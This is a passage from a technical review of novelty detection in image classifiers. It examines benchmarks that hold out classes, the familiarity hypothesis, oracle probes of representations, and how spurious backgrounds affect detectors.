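The last two rows depend on the window scores, which are invented, but the second row does not. If a photograph of an animal contains the same windows as a photograph of a cat, a BagNet gives both exactly the same logits, however the animal's body is arranged. Their representations, averaged over the windows, are also the same, so the Mahalanobis score can't separate the two photographs either.

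Ordinary networks are somewhat sensitive to how parts are arranged. ResNet-50's anagram score was low, at 16.7%, but well above the BagNets' scores. Models such as SigLIP are much more sensitive to arrangement, so a detector built on one of them has a better chance of noticing an unfamiliar body.

The rabbit from the original example belongs in the third row because its ears don't look like a cat's. With a threshold of 0.95, this imaginary detector would only just flag it as unfamiliar. An unfamiliar animal with a cat's coat and face would be harder to detect, even if its body were nothing like a cat's.

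## Benchmarks that hold out one class

A classifier that relies on fur and familiar parts should accept some unfamiliar animals as known. To test this, researchers need images of classes that the network never learned. In the late 2010s, most took these images from a different dataset. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested whether a detector could distinguish CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, scenes or random noise. Detectors often scored well, but they could do so without recognising any objects.

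### Why a different collection is an easy test

Ahmed and Courville demonstrated this with a detector that had no neural network. They fitted three bell curves to the pixel values of CIFAR-10 in each colour channel, and flagged pictures whose pixel values were unlikely under those curves. On four of five standard sets of unfamiliar pictures, its average precision was between 96.8% and 99.8%. On the fifth, mostly uniform patches of scenes, it was 58.1%, but measuring how many edges each picture contained gave about 87.5%.

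A detector can tell image collections apart by pixel values alone because each collection is selected and processed differently. Tiny ImageNet, one of the standard sources of unfamiliar test images, also contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, so a detector was scored as correct for flagging animals that the classifier had been trained to recognize.

The difference is also visible inside a network. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* reports the strongest activation at four depths of a ResNet-18 trained on four CIFAR-10 classes. Images of house numbers produced unusual activations in the early layers, which respond mainly to edges and textures. Images from the six remaining CIFAR-10 classes began to differ from the known classes only in later layers.

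### Removing one class at a time

Ahmed and Courville proposed taking the unfamiliar pictures from the same collection as the familiar ones. They removed one class from CIFAR-10, trained a network on the other nine, and ranked all the test pictures, including those of the removed class, by MSP. They repeated this for each of the ten classes, since a detector might do well on one class by luck. The pixel-value detector, which had done well on the older tests, averaged 11.2% on this one, where guessing gives about 10%.

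They repeated the experiment on STL-10, which has larger pictures, and on five groups of similar classes from ImageNet. The table gives their 2019 baseline results, averaged over the removed classes. The last column gives the class that MSP detected worst.

| Collection | Accuracy on known classes | Average precision | Guessing | Hardest class to detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.0% | 34.9% | 10% | automobile, 14.1% |
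| STL-10 | 85.8% | 21.1% | 10% | car, 14.5% |
| Hound breeds | 85.1% | 23.9% | 8.3% | bloodhound, 16.4% |
| Cars | 77.2% | 21.5% | 10% | ambulance, 11.1% |
| Snakes | 69.7% | 18.6% | 11.1% | green snake, 12.4% |
| Spiders | 68.4% | 21.2% | 16.7% | *Argiope aurantia*, 13.0% |
| Fungi | 88.2% | 42.6% | 16.7% | coral fungus, 25.4% |

The CIFAR-10 networks correctly classified 96% of the pictures from known classes. But only about a third of the pictures the detector flagged, averaged over recall levels, came from the removed class.

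Some of the results fit the furry-animal example. With dogs held out and cats among the known classes, average precision was 25.4%. Automobiles were much harder to detect, at 14.1%, probably because the networks mistook them for trucks. The failure therefore isn't limited to furry animals. The four furry classes (cats, deer, dogs and horses) averaged 37.2%, while the four vehicle classes averaged 28.2%. Deer were the easiest class to detect, at 49.1%, although the networks had learned the other three furry animals.

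The results also depend on which of two similar classes the network has learned. The score was 27.2% with trucks held out, almost twice the score with automobiles held out, and 38.1% with cats held out, well above the score with dogs held out. Resemblance alone can't explain these differences, because it is the same in both directions. The network may learn different cues depending on which class is present, or one class may be more varied than the other.

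Detection was worse than guessing when the held-out class was *Argiope aurantia*, a large garden spider. The networks therefore tended to be more confident about this unfamiliar spider than about the spiders they had been trained on. They also misclassified nearly a third of the known spiders, and an unsure classifier gives low probabilities to familiar pictures too, so detectors may fail mainly because the classifiers behind them are weak.

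### Do better classifiers make better detectors?

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Recognition*, argued that networks that classify known classes more accurately are also better at detecting new ones. They trained networks by three methods on five small benchmarks, each of which reserves some classes as new, and found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for detecting the new ones. The correlation is partly due to differences in difficulty between the benchmarks, because handwritten digits are easy both to classify and to tell apart from new digits, while Tiny ImageNet is hard in both respects.

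Their experiments on Tiny ImageNet alone are better evidence. They improved a plain classifier's training with more epochs, better learning-rate schedules, stronger data augmentation and label smoothing. Accuracy rose from 64.3% to 84.2% and AUROC from 0.696 to 0.830, which matched or beat the more elaborate methods of the time. Earlier papers had reported an AUROC of only 0.577 for the plain classifier, apparently because those networks were trained for just 30 epochs.

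These experiments used the maximum logit instead of the maximum probability. The softmax function depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 4, 1 and 0 give the same top probability, 0.94, as logits of 2, −1 and −2. The maximum logit is 4 in the first case and 2 in the second. Vaze and colleagues found that the representations of known classes grow in magnitude during training, while those of new classes grow less. The maximum logit keeps this information, much of which the softmax discards.

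They also gave a theoretical reason for the correlation, based on calibration. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it gives a probability of 0.7. Training with log-loss on unlimited data leads to perfect calibration. A classifier with fewer errors is probably closer to that ideal, so its low probabilities should be a better sign that something is new.

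This argument is incomplete because calibration describes only the classifier's answers about known classes. Suppose 99% of the furry animals in the test set are cats, and a classifier gives every furry animal a 0.99 probability of being a cat. It is perfectly calibrated on these pictures, but it will also give a rabbit a 0.99 probability of being a cat.

### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

Vaze and colleagues thought the small benchmarks were a poor test of novelty. In one, a network learns four kinds of vehicle and then has to reject bees, porcupines and babies. It could do this without being able to tell a new kind of vehicle from the ones it learned. Their replacement, the Semantic Shift Benchmark, sorts new classes by their similarity to the known ones.

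For ImageNet, the known classes are the usual 1,000, and the new ones come from ImageNet-21K, the much larger collection from which those 1,000 were drawn. WordNet, a dictionary arranged as a tree, connects all the classes, so the researchers could count the steps between any two. For each candidate class, they added up the steps to all the known classes, then chose 1,000 classes with high totals as an "Easy" set and 1,000 with low totals as a "Hard" set. A new class with one close relative among the known classes could therefore still count as easy if it was far from the rest.

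The other three parts cover birds, cars and aircraft. Every bird picture has labels for 312 attributes, such as bill shape or breast colour. The researchers used these labels to find which new species shared the most features with a known one. The table shows their results for a ResNet-50 with the maximum logit score.

| Part | Known classes | Accuracy | AUROC, Easy | AUROC, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
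| Birds | 100 | 86.2% | 0.883 | 0.793 |
| Cars | 98 | 97.1% | 0.940 | 0.822 |
| Aircraft | 50 | 91.7% | 0.907 | 0.823 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 78.8% | 0.787 | 0.728 |

The similarity of new classes to the known ones matters much more than the number of new classes. Moving from the Easy to the Hard set on ImageNet lowered AUROC by 5 to 6 points, while raising the number of randomly chosen new classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by about 0.6 points.

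The correlation with accuracy also appeared on ImageNet but was weaker. Across architectures, it was 0.88 for the Hard set and 0.63 for the Easy set. Among five ResNets of different depths, it was at least 0.99 for both sets.

### When more accuracy stops helping

Ahmed and Courville warned that "improved test set accuracy is not enough", citing an experiment in which masking part of each training picture slightly raised accuracy but didn't improve detection. Newer, larger studies support this warning for classifiers that already perform well.

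Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, compared 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet, that differed only in training method. They averaged the AUROC of 21 detectors over eight sets of unfamiliar pictures, including the Hard set. Among networks less accurate than the standard ResNet-50, which scores 76.2%, detection improved with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38). Among those at least as accurate as the standard network, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08).

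Krumpl and colleagues attributed the decline to training techniques, such as blending pairs of training pictures, that raise accuracy but make the maximum logits of familiar and unfamiliar pictures overlap more. The size of the decline depended on the detector and was slight for a few. The improvement at the lower end arose because most of the less accurate networks had been trained to resist deliberately disturbed pictures, which reduces accuracy and compresses the logits. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, co-authored by Vaze, also reports a positive relationship on small collections and a negative one on large ones, but it covers only a few training methods.

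The two positions are compatible. A weak classifier has learned few features that separate the known classes, and learning better ones also helps it detect new classes. But two classifiers can reach the same accuracy using different cues, so accuracy doesn't show which one will miss the new animal. On the cars in the Semantic Shift Benchmark, the network identified 97.1% of the known car models correctly, but its AUROC for similar new ones was 0.822. Improving a poor classifier is therefore a sensible first step, but high test accuracy is weak evidence that a classifier will detect new classes.

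### Steps along the tree of life

Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, measured the effect of similarity in finer steps. They trained one set of networks on iNaturalist photographs of 745 bird species and another on photographs of 1,501 insect species. They trained every network from scratch because one pretrained on ImageNet might have already seen some of the "new" species.

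One benchmark sorts new species by "hops", the number of steps up the biological classification needed to reach a group that also contains a known species. A new bird from the same genus as a known bird is one hop away. New species up to four hops away are still birds in the bird experiment and insects in the insect experiment. Plants and fungi are seven hops away.

Detection was worst at one hop, where the maximum logit score gave an AUROC of 0.680 for birds and 0.753 for insects. Lang and colleagues called this the "familiarity trap", in which a network mistakes a new species for a similar known one with high confidence. They pointed out that similarity usually helps in machine learning, for example when a network trained on one task is applied to a related one.

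AUROC generally rose with distance but fell between six and seven hops. This drop is surprising because plants look nothing like birds. Lang and colleagues suggested that plants seem familiar because they often appear in the background of bird and insect photographs. If so, a detector can accept a picture because it resembles the background of the training photographs, even if it resembles no known animal.

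In their results, better detection sometimes came with higher accuracy and sometimes with lower accuracy. Networks that had learned individual species were more accurate than networks that had learned only broader groups, and they were better at detecting new birds at every distance the researchers compared. But when the researchers used a penalty to train networks to ignore what related species have in common, detection at one hop improved while accuracy fell, until the penalty became too strong.

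One-hop species are a demanding test, and a low score doesn't necessarily mean the network took a shortcut. Two birds of the same genus may differ only in a wing bar or leg colour, and a photograph may not show the difference.

### New classes without a change in appearance

Even new classes from ImageNet-21K can be unreliable, because its categories overlap. For example, its "herbivore" class contains pictures of cattle, which are a known class. To build ImageNet-OOD, Yang and colleagues removed the known classes, everything above or below them in the WordNet tree, and any class that people could not tell apart from a known one by eye, such as violas, which look like violins. ImageNet-OOD has 31,807 pictures in 637 classes, gathered in the same way as the training pictures.

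A detector built on an untrained network with random weights has learned no classes, so it should do no better than guessing. When tested, such detectors nevertheless flagged blurred pictures as unfamiliar and accepted noisy ones as familiar. On ImageNet-OOD they scored close to 0.5, which is chance level, so crude image statistics don't give away the answer there as they did in the older tests.

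Yang and colleagues compared nine detectors on 13 trained convolutional networks. On ImageNet-OOD, maximum softmax probability (MSP) had an average AUROC of 0.798, the best alternative reached 0.807, and the Mahalanobis score reached only 0.648. On OpenImage-O, whose images come from a different source than the training images, MSP scored 0.846 and the best method 0.901. Much of the apparent progress over MSP therefore disappeared when the unfamiliar images came from the same source as the training images.

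The maximum logit did slightly better than MSP, although the two methods ranked the new classes almost identically. It did better because it gave higher familiarity scores to pictures of known classes that the network had misclassified, which has little to do with recognising new classes.

Yang and colleagues excluded all living things from ImageNet-OOD because WordNet mixes biological groups with everyday ones such as "herbivore". The benchmark is a clean test of new objects, but it doesn't test how a detector treats a new furry animal.

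### The strongest recent results

*ClusterMine* (2025) describes a method that compares pictures with concepts mined from text, and presents it as the state of the art for detecting new classes close to the known ones. The method's AUROC on the Semantic Shift Benchmark was 0.860. A change of collection is still much easier to detect than a similar new class. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) adds a second signal to existing detectors, and its best combination on a ConvNeXt-B network scored 0.965 on photographs from iNaturalist but 0.813 on the Hard set. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), one detector scored 0.993 on the iNaturalist photographs and 0.765 on the Hard set.

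*Revealing the Two Sides of Data Augmentation* (2024) reports gains of only one to two points over Vaze and colleagues' method on the benchmark's birds, cars and aircraft. Researchers still use these three collections, most recently in *SmoothOperator* (2026).

The Semantic Shift Benchmark and ImageNet-OOD both take their new classes from ImageNet-21K. This gives an advantage to networks that learned from the labels of ImageNet-21K before their final training on the 1,000 known classes, because they have probably been taught to recognise many of the new ones. Five of the eight classifiers that Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* were trained this way, and Vaze and colleagues had noticed the same problem with an earlier transformer. A high score from such a network doesn't show how the detector would treat a species missing from all its training data.

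Rozumnyi and colleagues also built a harder test from mistakes in ImageNet. They re-examined 2,597 validation pictures that other annotators could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes, and found 655 that clearly showed an object outside those classes. One, labelled "electric ray", shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish. These 655 pictures went through the same selection as the pictures of known classes. More than half show a close relative of the labelled class, such as another breed or a species from the same genus.

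The best detector built on a supervised classifier accepted 64.4% of these pictures as known, and the best one for a standard ResNet-50 accepted 80.2%. The test is hard by design, because a person had already misidentified every picture in it. The training pictures may also contain similar mistakes, in which case a network that accepts a barb as an electric ray has learned the mistake from its training data.

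### Why a miss doesn't identify the cue

Images of automobiles and trucks share painted metal, wheels, windscreens, headlights, a boxy outline and a road underneath. If a network trained on trucks accepts an automobile, any of these could be the reason.

Sorting new classes by similarity doesn't separate the cues either. As the distance between two birds shrinks from four hops to one, their plumage, bills, outlines and habitats all tend to become more alike. The drop in AUROC shows that resemblance causes misses, but it doesn't show which of these similarities is responsible.

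Some of the cues aren't part of the object. Ahmed and Courville noticed that ringneck snakes are so small that people usually photograph them in their hands, and that race cars usually appear on race tracks. A detector might flag a ringneck snake as unfamiliar because none of the known snakes were photographed in a hand, or accept an unfamiliar snake because someone was holding it.

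## Measurements of what a detector sees in an unfamiliar object

Researchers can't tell from a detector's score why it accepted an automobile as a truck. They have therefore examined the representation to find out which features an unfamiliar object activates and whether those features contain enough information to separate it from the known classes.

### The familiarity hypothesis

A detector could flag a horned animal as unfamiliar because it has horns, or because it lacks something that the known animals have. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, argued that detectors based on the maximum logit succeed mostly because familiar features are missing, not because new ones are present.

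The argument starts from how the final layer computes a logit. Each number in the representation is the activation of one feature, which is roughly how strongly the picture contains some learned pattern. Apart from a constant, the logit for class k is a weighted sum of the activations:

logitₖ = wₖ₁f₁ + wₖ₂f₂ + wₖ₃f₃ + …

Here fⱼ is the activation of feature j, and wₖⱼ is the weight that class k gives it. Suppose "cat" gives a weight of 2 to fur and 1 each to a cat's ears and paws. A typical cat activates these features at 1.5, 1 and 1, so its logit is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. A lizard whose feet look slightly like paws might activate only the paw feature, at 0.5, and get a logit of 0.5. A cat-like animal with horns also gets 5 if no feature responds to horns. A network that has never needed horns to tell its classes apart may well have no such feature.

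Dietterich and Guyer first counted active features, meaning those with an activation above a given threshold. They trained a DenseNet, a type of convolutional network, on six CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on all ten. At a threshold of 1, pictures of the six known classes had about 10 active features, while pictures of the four novel classes had about 6. Pictures of the known classes had more active features at every threshold except the lowest.

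This pattern may not hold for every network. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) noted in *COSTARR* that some researchers had found representations of smaller magnitude for unfamiliar objects, as the hypothesis would suggest, but others had found larger ones.

### Blurring the object

The missing activity could also come from the background. To check this, Dietterich and Guyer used PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs in which annotators have outlined the objects. They trained a network on eight of its classes, including dogs, birds and trains, with extra pictures from ImageNet. They treated seven other classes, including cats, buses and sofas, as novel.

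They then made a copy of each picture with the object heavily blurred and the background left sharp. If blurring the object lowered a feature's activation, the feature normally responded to something in the object. If blurring raised the activation, the feature normally responded to the object's absence.

The researchers compared each feature's contribution in a novel picture with its average contribution in known pictures. The table shows the result for the picture that the detector ranked most novel.

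| Effect of blurring known objects on the feature | Weight for the predicted class | Amount by which these features lowered the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Activation falls | Positive | 6.23 |
| Activation rises | Negative | 1.11 |
| Activation falls | Negative | 0.13 |
| Activation rises | Positive | 0.05 |

The first row contains the familiar features, such as a dog's fur or face, that normally raise the class's logit. Their absence accounted for most of the fall. They also accounted for nearly all the variation in the detector's novelty scores across all 857 novel pictures.

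In the novel pictures that looked most familiar, these features contributed more to the logit than they did in the average known picture. This is the kind of failure in the furry-animal example, but Dietterich and Guyer didn't identify the patterns that the features responded to. Blurring removes fur, eyes and other internal detail but leaves the object's outline visible. A feature that responds only to the outline might not change at all, so the experiment provides little evidence about global shape.

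The detector was also fairly weak in this test, with an AUROC of 0.67. When blurred copies replaced the known pictures, the AUROC fell to 0.54, so the detector could barely tell a hidden known object from a novel one. This fits the hypothesis, which predicts false alarms whenever something covers a familiar object.

*All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) reports consistent results from comparing two ways of preparing unfamiliar pictures for a network trained on CIFAR-10. Resized pictures, which keep the whole object, were harder to detect as unfamiliar than cropped pictures, which break up the object's structure.

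Dietterich and Guyer's prediction that the maximum logit would beat the Mahalanobis score has held up less well. They reasoned that each logit uses only the features relevant to its class, while the Mahalanobis score uses all of them. In their tests on CIFAR-10, the maximum logit averaged 0.883 and the Mahalanobis score 0.597. But when Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on eight newer classifiers, versions of the Mahalanobis score accepted the fewest unfamiliar objects on six of them. Most of these versions first scale every representation to the same length, so the earlier result may reflect a weakness of the original score rather than of distance measures in general.

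### Why a new animal can look familiar

The weighted sum also shows when a detector will miss a new animal. The difference between an average cat's logit and the new animal's logit is

wₖ₁(f̄₁ − f₁) + wₖ₂(f̄₂ − f₂) + …

where f̄ⱼ is the average activation of feature j for cats. A term is zero if the animal activates the feature as strongly as a cat does, or if "cat" gives the feature no weight. An animal that matches a cat on every feature with a nonzero weight therefore gets a cat's logit, whatever the rest of it looks like. If fur had nearly all the weight, matching fur would be enough.

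An unfamiliar part can still affect the score if it activates features that other classes use. Suppose the horned animal gets logits of 5 for cat and 0 for frog and snake, which gives an MSP of 0.987. If its horns raise the frog logit to 4, the MSP falls to 0.73, and a detector with a threshold of 0.8 flags the animal. The maximum logit stays at 5, so a detector that uses it doesn't respond to the horns.

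The same problem arises when two objects appear in one picture. Dietterich and Guyer pointed out that a familiar object can activate all the expected features and so hide a novel object beside it. They suggested finding the objects first and scoring each one separately.

Rabinowitz and colleagues proposed a related explanation called the attenuation hypothesis. A feature that is useful for recognising frogs may have almost no weight for "cat". If an unfamiliar animal activates both cat and frog features, the representation contains evidence that something is odd, but the small weight removes that evidence from the cat logit. Their method, COSTARR, compares the features with the average for the predicted class, both before and after weighting, and multiplies the similarity by a rescaled logit.

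In one ImageNet class, the average logit was 8.96 for known pictures and 8.14 for unfamiliar ones, while the average COSTARR scores were 0.647 and 0.369. This example favors COSTARR because the researchers picked unfamiliar pictures that the classifier was most confident about, which puts the logit at a disadvantage. The gains in their wider tests were smaller. On NINCO, a hand-checked collection of objects outside the ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 scored 0.699 with COSTARR and 0.664 with MSP, on a measure that combines detection with classification accuracy. A better score can therefore use some of the evidence that a logit discards, but only if the network has learned features that respond to that evidence.

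### Dogs shown to a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks

In the test by Li and colleagues that comes closest to the furry-animal example, the Mahalanobis score was little better than guessing at separating dogs from the three known classes. The network, a ResNet-18, classified new pictures of those classes with 95% accuracy. In a plot of the two directions in which the representations varied most, the points for dogs almost entirely covered those for cats.

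Dogs share much more with cats than fur, so the experiment doesn't show that texture was responsible.

The result is also weaker evidence of missing information than it seems. A plot of two directions can't rule out differences in other directions, and neither can a low Mahalanobis score. In Dietterich and Guyer's tests on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis score did badly on networks for which the maximum logit worked well.

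In a companion experiment, Li and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, to tell automobiles from trucks. It classified many dogs as trucks, with almost the same confidence as for real trucks. Dogs and trucks share neither texture nor overall shape, so a classifier can confidently assign an object to a class it doesn't obviously resemble.

The familiarity hypothesis doesn't explain this case well, since a dog should lack most of a truck's features. One possible reason is that there were only two classes. With two classes, the softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, so a picture can be classified as a truck because it lacks the features of an automobile.

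Li and colleagues also tested ImageNet classifiers on photographs of surface textures, including a category called "striped". Detectors based on the logits did no better than chance on the striped pictures, because the classifiers were as confident about them as about known objects. The same detectors did better on the collection as a whole. The striped result agrees with Hoak and colleagues' finding that a computer-generated texture can produce a confident answer even when no object is present.

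### Missing information and unused information

A detector can fail because the representation doesn't distinguish the novel object from the known ones, or because the representation distinguishes them but the score doesn't use the difference. Li and colleagues separated the two causes with a test they called an oracle:

1. Run known and novel pictures through a trained classifier and record their representations.
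2. Train a linear classifier on some of these representations to tell known from novel.
3. Measure its AUROC on the rest.

The oracle estimates how well any detector could do with the same representation. It isn't a usable detector itself, because it learns from examples of the very classes it has to detect. If the oracle fails, the representation probably lacks the information needed to detect those classes. When it succeeds and the Mahalanobis score fails, the representation contains that information but the score doesn't use it.

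The researchers then tested whether irrelevant features were obscuring the useful ones. They applied principal component analysis to the representations of known and novel pictures together, to find the directions in which those representations varied most. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, choosing the number that gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC.

Suppose the ordinary score has an AUROC of 0.75, the score with selected directions reaches 0.86, and the oracle reaches 0.92. Of the total error of 0.25, 0.11 comes from irrelevant features, 0.08 from information that the representation lacks, and 0.06 from other weaknesses of the score.

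The tests used two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with three collections of novel pictures. Even the oracle couldn't fully separate the harder collections from the known classes, so some of the information needed to separate them was missing. Selecting directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle.

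Selecting the directions requires examples of the novel pictures, so it can't be done in advance. The best 32 directions for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that collection but made it worse on photographs of textures and on iNaturalist.

The oracle gives only an estimate. It is linear, so it could miss information that a more complex classifier would find. It could also overstate how much information about objects the network encodes, because it may learn to tell two image collections apart by differences in cameras or image processing.

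### Why known pictures can't identify the useful features

A simple calculation shows how much irrelevant features can worsen detection. Suppose the features of the known pictures are independent, and each follows a bell curve centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Novel pictures differ only in the first feature, which is centred at 2. A detector designed with this knowledge would use only the first feature. The Mahalanobis score, fitted to the known pictures, adds up the squares of all the features, including the irrelevant ones.

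| Number of features | AUROC of the Mahalanobis score | AUROC using only the first feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.92 |

The representation contains the same useful information in every row. With 100 features, ordinary variation in the other 99 hides most of it.

Even with one feature, the Mahalanobis score does slightly worse than a detector that treats only high values as novel, which reaches an AUROC of 0.92. This is because the Mahalanobis score also treats values far below zero as novel. Li and colleagues used this case to show that the most accurate model of the known data isn't always the best detector. But the known pictures don't indicate which detector to choose. If the novel pictures were centred at −2, the detector that looks only for high values would have an AUROC of 0.08, while the Mahalanobis score would still reach 0.86.

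Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, proved a related result for Gaussian data. If the novel inputs have the same spread as the known ones, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score depends on the distance between the two centres but not on the direction from one to the other. A supervised classifier can learn that direction from labelled examples.

Balachandran also tested a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, using CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar images. A linear classifier trained on examples from both datasets separated them with an AUROC of 0.953, while the better of two detectors fitted only to known images reached 0.635.

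In 19 other tests, on images, text and documents, the supervised classifier's AUROC was between 0.87 and 1.00. Its lead over the best ordinary detector was close to zero when the unfamiliar inputs were very different from the known ones, mostly between 0.02 and 0.10 when they were similar, and 0.29 in the hardest case. These figures are only a rough measure of unused information, because some of the detectors used different features from the supervised classifier.

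### Larger models and training sets

A network trained on more varied pictures should learn more features, and some of them may help with new classes. Dietterich and Guyer tested this on a small scale with ten known and ten novel classes from CIFAR-100. Adding the other 80 classes to the training set raised the AUROC of the maximum logit from 0.757 to 0.886, even though they computed the score from only the original ten logits.

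Li and colleagues extended their oracle test to 12 networks, from a ResNet-18 to the largest version of DINOv2, which was trained on a huge collection of internet images. On ImageNet-OOD, the oracle improved slowly as the networks and their training sets grew, and its error (1 minus AUROC) was still above 0.05 with the largest DINOv2. The best of six ordinary detectors did worse than the oracle on every network, and selecting features recovered much of the difference. Larger networks were therefore missing less information, but the detectors still left much of the available information unused.

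Rozumnyi and colleagues found an even larger gap on their set of 655 mislabelled ImageNet pictures. They tested vision-language models, which classify a picture by comparing its representation with those of the class names. With only the 1,000 ImageNet class names, the best detector for SigLIP 2 classified 71.8% of the unfamiliar objects as known.

The researchers then added the correct names of the unfamiliar objects to the list. They scored each picture by the ImageNet names' share of its total similarity to all the names, so a fish that matched "Denison barb" better than "electric ray" got a low score. SigLIP 2 then accepted only 6.0% of the unfamiliar objects, which shows that its representation already contained most of the information needed to reject them.

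Supplying the right names turns novelty detection into ordinary recognition, and no one could supply them for an undiscovered species. A more realistic version used a language model to list close relatives of every known class. The detector then accepted 51.3% of the unfamiliar objects as known.

### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues concluded that using a classifier trained only on known classes to detect new ones is "fundamentally flawed". A conference version, the position paper *Position* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), makes the same case. They argue that the Mahalanobis score measures whether a picture's features are unusual and MSP measures whether the classifier is unsure which known label to choose, but that neither measures whether the picture comes from a new class.

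A classifier can be unsure about a photograph that contains several ImageNet objects, even though nothing in it is new. When only such photographs served as the known pictures, detectors could hardly distinguish them from ImageNet-OOD, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Classifiers can also be confident about new objects. Across 14 networks and three collections, when the MSP threshold was set to accept 95% of the known pictures, MSP also accepted an average of 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones.

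Li and colleagues argued that several popular improvements leave this problem in place:

- Combining MSP with the Mahalanobis score helped on photographs of textures but not consistently elsewhere. If the representation doesn't distinguish the novel object, both scores fail.
- Bayesian methods and ensembles measure uncertainty about the network's weights. That uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, but new classes don't disappear. In a test with three known classes, detection got worse with more training data.
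- Adding an "other" class works only if its examples resemble the new objects. The researchers trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". It rejected bottles and cans, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.
- Generative models estimate p(x), which is how likely a picture is among the known ones. The probability that the picture is new depends on p(x | new) / p(x), so the detector also needs to know what new pictures look like. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet failed badly on photographs of textures, although it did reasonably well on iNaturalist.

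The last argument applies to every detector, whether or not it uses a classifier. No method can determine p(x | new) from known pictures alone, so every detector relies on an assumption about what new objects look like. Calling a detector "misspecified" is therefore a less damaging criticism than it sounds. A detector that measures something slightly different from whether an object is new can still be useful if the two usually agree.

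The familiarity hypothesis explains why detectors often reject unfamiliar objects. Most of these objects lack some of the features that the classifier expects, so their logits are lower. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested detectors on EVA-02, a large vision transformer, with thresholds that accepted 95% of the known pictures. The best detector accepted only 1.2% of unfamiliar plants and 16.9% of the objects in NINCO, but it accepted 65.0% of the team's mislabelled ImageNet pictures, many of which show close relatives of known classes.

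Those figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best of 21 detectors separately for each collection, and the best one for plants was not the best one for NINCO. Someone who doesn't know what kind of object to expect can't make that choice. Li and colleagues found the same difficulty when they selected features.

Later work has mostly refined their argument. Balachandran agrees with it and describes the gap they found between the oracle and ordinary detectors as the same one found in the 2026 tests. The method of Rabinowitz and colleagues improves detection without retraining, which partly contradicts the claim that there is no simple fix, but the gains are modest.

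Dietterich and Guyer had already expected better uncertainty estimates to bring only modest improvements as long as the features measured familiarity. They drew a more practical conclusion than Li and colleagues. They still considered the maximum logit a good detector, and recommended training networks to learn more specific features that novel objects would not activate.

That advice matters most when the known and novel classes belong to one narrow domain, because they then share most of their features. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes detecting new classes within a single domain as "largely unsolved". This problem arises whenever someone gives a bird or insect classifier a photo of a species it hasn't learned.

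## Experiments that vary the cue shared by known and novel objects

Researchers can find out which shared cue makes a detector miss an unfamiliar animal by changing how well a cue predicts the label during training, or whether the unfamiliar animal's picture contains it, and then measuring the effect on detection. So far they have done this for backgrounds, colours and image styles.

### Changing how well the background predicts the label

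Ming, Yin and Li (2022) ran an early experiment of this kind in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained ResNet-18 networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds in Waterbirds, the dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They varied the correlation r, the share of each type of bird that appears on its usual background. The background gives no information about the type of bird at r = 0.5, while at r = 0.9, 90% of waterbirds are on water and 90% of landbirds on land.

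They then tested the networks on two groups of novel pictures. One group showed land or water, like the training backgrounds, and the other came from three unrelated collections, one of house numbers and two of scenes. They measured familiarity with the energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of exp(z) over the class logits z. It is usually close to the maximum logit, and for logits of 4, 1 and 0 it is 4.07. The table shows averages over four training runs, with the three unrelated collections combined.

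| Correlation r | FPR@95, land or water | FPR@95, unrelated pictures | AUROC, land or water | AUROC, unrelated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.9% | 19.2% | 0.885 | 0.928 |
| 0.7 | 74.2% | 37.4% | 0.810 | 0.925 |
| 0.9 | 74.4% | 51.3% | 0.798 | 0.868 |

Detection got worse as the background became more predictive. The networks also labelled 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds, so they were using the background.

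It is less clear that the shared background caused the extra misses. Between r = 0.5 and r = 0.9, the share of novel pictures accepted as known rose by about 15 percentage points for land and water, but by 32 points for the unrelated pictures, which don't have the familiar backgrounds. AUROC fell by similar amounts for both groups. The threshold may be one reason. A network that relies on the background will assign lower confidence to a waterbird on land. A threshold that accepts 95% of the known pictures must then be low enough to include many of those birds, so it also accepts more novel pictures of every kind.

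The large difference between the two groups is not good evidence either, because it already existed at r = 0.5, when the background did not predict the label. House numbers are also easy to detect for reasons unrelated to backgrounds. The results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 12 points for the land and water scenes.

Ming and colleagues illustrated the problem with a boat on water, but their test pictures contained no such object. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024), which uses the same kind of test, describes the pictures as showing only land and water. The experiment therefore measures whether a detector flags a scene without a bird, not whether it flags an unfamiliar animal.

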